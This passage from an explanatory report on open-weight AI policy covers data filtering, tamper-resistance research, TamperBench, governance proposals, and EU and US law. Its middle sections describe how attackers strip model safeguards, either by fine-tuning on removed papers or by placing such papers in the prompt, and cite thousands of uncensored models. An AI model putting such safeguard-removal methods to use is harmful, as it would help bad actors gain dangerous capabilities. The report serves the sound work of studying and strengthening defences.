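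The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested them with a multiple-choice exam of about 1,200 questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. On the version of the exam hardest to pass with test-taking tricks, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering lowered their scores in other subjects little or not at all.

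The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of scientific papers about the subject removed from their training data. After 10,000 training steps, these models still scored below the model trained on unfiltered data. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that led the work, calls the result resistance rather than robustness in its plain account, *Deep Ignorance*, because enough good data would eventually teach the model what it lacks. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle would then be finding the right papers, which might stop an isolated amateur but probably not a state.

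An attacker can also skip the training. When the researchers put a summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could find such papers itself. Other safeguards made this harder, but they failed once an attacker combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also dispute the strength of the main result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they re-examined the same models and concluded that filtering may have given them little or no real resistance to tampering.

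Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best against whole fields of science and poorly against simple habits such as rudeness. It would also give honest users such as vaccine researchers a worse assistant.

Like a delayed release, even a perfect filter would achieve little unless other developers did the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* lists safer open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries because the models cross borders and no single developer can control their misuse.

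### Making a model harder to alter

Some researchers go further and train a model to be bad at the dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a subject and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

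An attacker then needed more data to undo the work than with filtering alone, and the difference grew with the size of the model. The attacker needed about three times as many tokens for the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, and 20 times as many for the largest, which had about a billion. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine, but its other abilities barely changed.

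Even after a twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as 16 long novels and roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's training data. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues compared exam scores. Until researchers agree on a measure, a claim that a model "resists tampering" is hard to interpret.

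*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test for the more usual safeguard, trained refusals. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened against it. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Every model was seriously vulnerable to at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means full and convincing help with harmful requests.

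According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that a recent preprint had found no current approach that withstands all tampering attacks. That finding fits the results for refusals well. TamperBench didn't focus on models that never learned the dangerous knowledge, so filtering still looks like the more promising method, at least for biology.

People already remove safeguards on a large scale. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had tuned to lack them. Many of those developers probably wanted an assistant that refused fewer requests, but criminals can use these models without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

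### An open generalist and licensed specialists

Another group of proposals would divide the core by subject. In one version of the "open agency" proposal, anyone could build and copy a general model that reads, plans and writes but knows little about virology or weapons. For those subjects it would call on specialist AI services. Regulators would approve each service, and users would need clearance for the most dangerous knowledge. Competition authorities would make sure that different companies or nonprofits ran the services, so that none controlled every field.

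The hospital software firm could run the general model on its own servers without a licence. A vaccine laboratory would have to identify itself to use a virology service, and the service would record its questions. EleutherAI suggests something similar for closed models, where a company would connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for users it trusts. An approved scientist would lose little, because filtered models can use documents placed in the prompt.

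The plan's weak point is that an attacker who already has the papers doesn't need the specialist service, and many of the papers are in ordinary journals. The plan would work better for knowledge that is still secret, and worst for hacking, where filtering is also weakest.

Someone would also have to stop people from training a general model with virology capabilities. The proposal's supporters accept that this would take close monitoring of computing power, perhaps with chips that block unapproved models. That is a lot of control for a plan meant to spread power, and it might also let a government switch off the open part of the core.

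Under the "regulated source" proposal, organisations that meet a safety standard would share their models' code and other knowledge only among themselves. They could study and improve one another's work, which might reduce the pressure to race. The regulator would include governments, universities and civil society groups, and could limit profits more strictly for some uses than for others.

Critics reply that this would concentrate power more than closed models do. Today anyone with enough money can train a model and keep it secret, but under this plan they would first need a regulator's permission. One critic called it nationalisation by another name. Defenders answer that many qualified groups would share what each company now keeps to itself, so capabilities would spread further. Who is right depends on how many organisations could meet the standard. If only five companies could afford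 to, the plan would protect them from competition, but with 500 members it would be hard to keep the weights from leaking.

Nobody has tried either plan at scale. The closest existing arrangements are the trusted access programmes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai run for security work, in which each company decides whom to trust.

### Spreading ownership

People can share control of an AI company without getting its model weights. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. He considers this arrangement very imperfect, but thinks it compares well with a secret national project or a new international body.

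He has three reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike a new institution for AGI. Rich and powerful people who own shares would have a reason to defend the company's independence, and foreign governments would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Finally, the plan could start at once, since it resembles what already exists.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything), to compare the plan with an American national project. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned equal shares of the project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

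The comparison is fair, but a national project is easy to beat on this measure. The comparison also lumps together money and influence, which Bostrom's own example separates. He imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If investors around the world held 99 ordinary shares for every founder's share, they would own 99 percent of the company, but the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. Bostrom says these numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But founders rarely give up control willingly. When he wrote the paper, anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, yet a few insiders controlled both companies.

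Shareholders would also depend on the host government. Bostrom wants it to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell. The company could put data centres in several countries, and those countries could take them over if the host broke its promise. The host could still restrict exports. An investor in Paris who owned part of Anthropic in June 2026 would still have lost access to its best models on the same day as everyone else.

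Compared with an open core, this plan keeps the weights away from criminals and pays for the training. But customers would get no protection from high prices and no copy of the weights to fall back on. The single-company version would even let governments hold back that company's competitors. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

### Public models and guaranteed access

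A government can own a model on behalf of its citizens. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights, along with its data and training code. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 630 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as Marin. A small country can therefore build a fairly large model that is open-source in the strict sense. Apertus was competitive with other fully open models but far behind the leading models.

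A public model doesn't need to earn a profit, and voters have some say over the people who run it. It can also be closed, if a state decides that publishing the weights would be too dangerous, but citizens then have to trust the state with their questions and with the model's capabilities. A closed public model would also give a leader planning a coup the loyal AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Publishing the weights and having independent management reduce that danger.

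A law could guarantee access to a leading closed model without changing who owns it. The owner would have to serve every lawful customer on published terms, much as many countries require of telephone companies and railways. The company would keep its filters and monitoring and could still ban people who misused the model, but it could no longer refuse customers because they were competitors or weaken answers for people doing research on language models.

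Such a law would need a rule on prices, because a right to buy the model means little if the fee is nearly everything the customer earns from it. Regulators would then have to estimate a fair price for a product that changes every few months, which is difficult even for electricity. The law would also have to bind the government. A duty on Anthropic to serve its customers wouldn't have helped them in June 2026, because the Commerce Department ordered the restriction. Even with such a law, a dissident would still have to send her questions to a company.

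The three leading closed developers have not been under a general duty of this kind, so its effects on them are unknown. It would probably do more for businesses that worry about prices and exclusion than for people who need privacy.

### European and American law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act favours open models, within limits. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

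| Type of general-purpose model | Developer's main duties |
|---|---|
| Open licence, no "systemic risk" | Follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Other licence, no "systemic risk" | The same, plus technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and a representative in the EU if the developer is based elsewhere |
| "Systemic risk", with any licence | All of the above, plus testing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack |

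The exemption therefore excludes the models that most worry critics of open release. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (1,000 × 10²²). Covenant-72B, Marin and Apertus are below that threshold, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is unusually capable. The threshold is crude, since a count of operations would have given little warning of GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability.

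The licence also has to be truly open. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's condition for Llama 3.1 fails that test. Moonshot's revenue threshold for Kimi K3 probably does too, and Z.ai's security review for very large hosts might.

The exemption helps the core layer much more than the application layer. If the hospital software firm sold a tool that diagnosed patients, the Act's rules for high-risk products would apply even if every part of the tool were open. But under the guidelines, fine-tuning a model would normally give the firm the duties of a model developer only if it took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

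For models that do pose systemic risk, the Act requires much the same precautions of open and closed developers. A closed developer can meet some of these duties after release by monitoring its users and fixing problems, while an open developer has to do nearly all of its work beforehand. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that such rules put open developers at an unfair disadvantage, and that governments should permit powerful open models unless the risk is unacceptable and nothing less burdensome would reduce it. Critics of open release would answer that the disadvantage reflects a real difference in risk.

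The United States has no comparable law, and it does not appear to have made a general decision on whether businesses and private citizens may use Chinese open-weight models. In practice they do, and AT&T and Prime Intellect are two examples. Hall's Scientific American article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes the growing popularity of these models as a problem for an American approach that relies on developers' own safeguards. He wrote it shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety.

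The government has decided some narrower questions. In 2025 several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because they worried about where users' data would go. That worry doesn't apply to a copy of the model running on an agency's own machines, though a hidden behaviour in the weights would still be a danger. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models and told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese ones, which CAISI has since done.

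Export controls, which the department used against Anthropic, are a poor tool for this because they restrict what leaves the country and generally don't cover technology that is already freely available. The department has a separate power to block foreign technology that threatens national security, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, or American firms from building it into their products.
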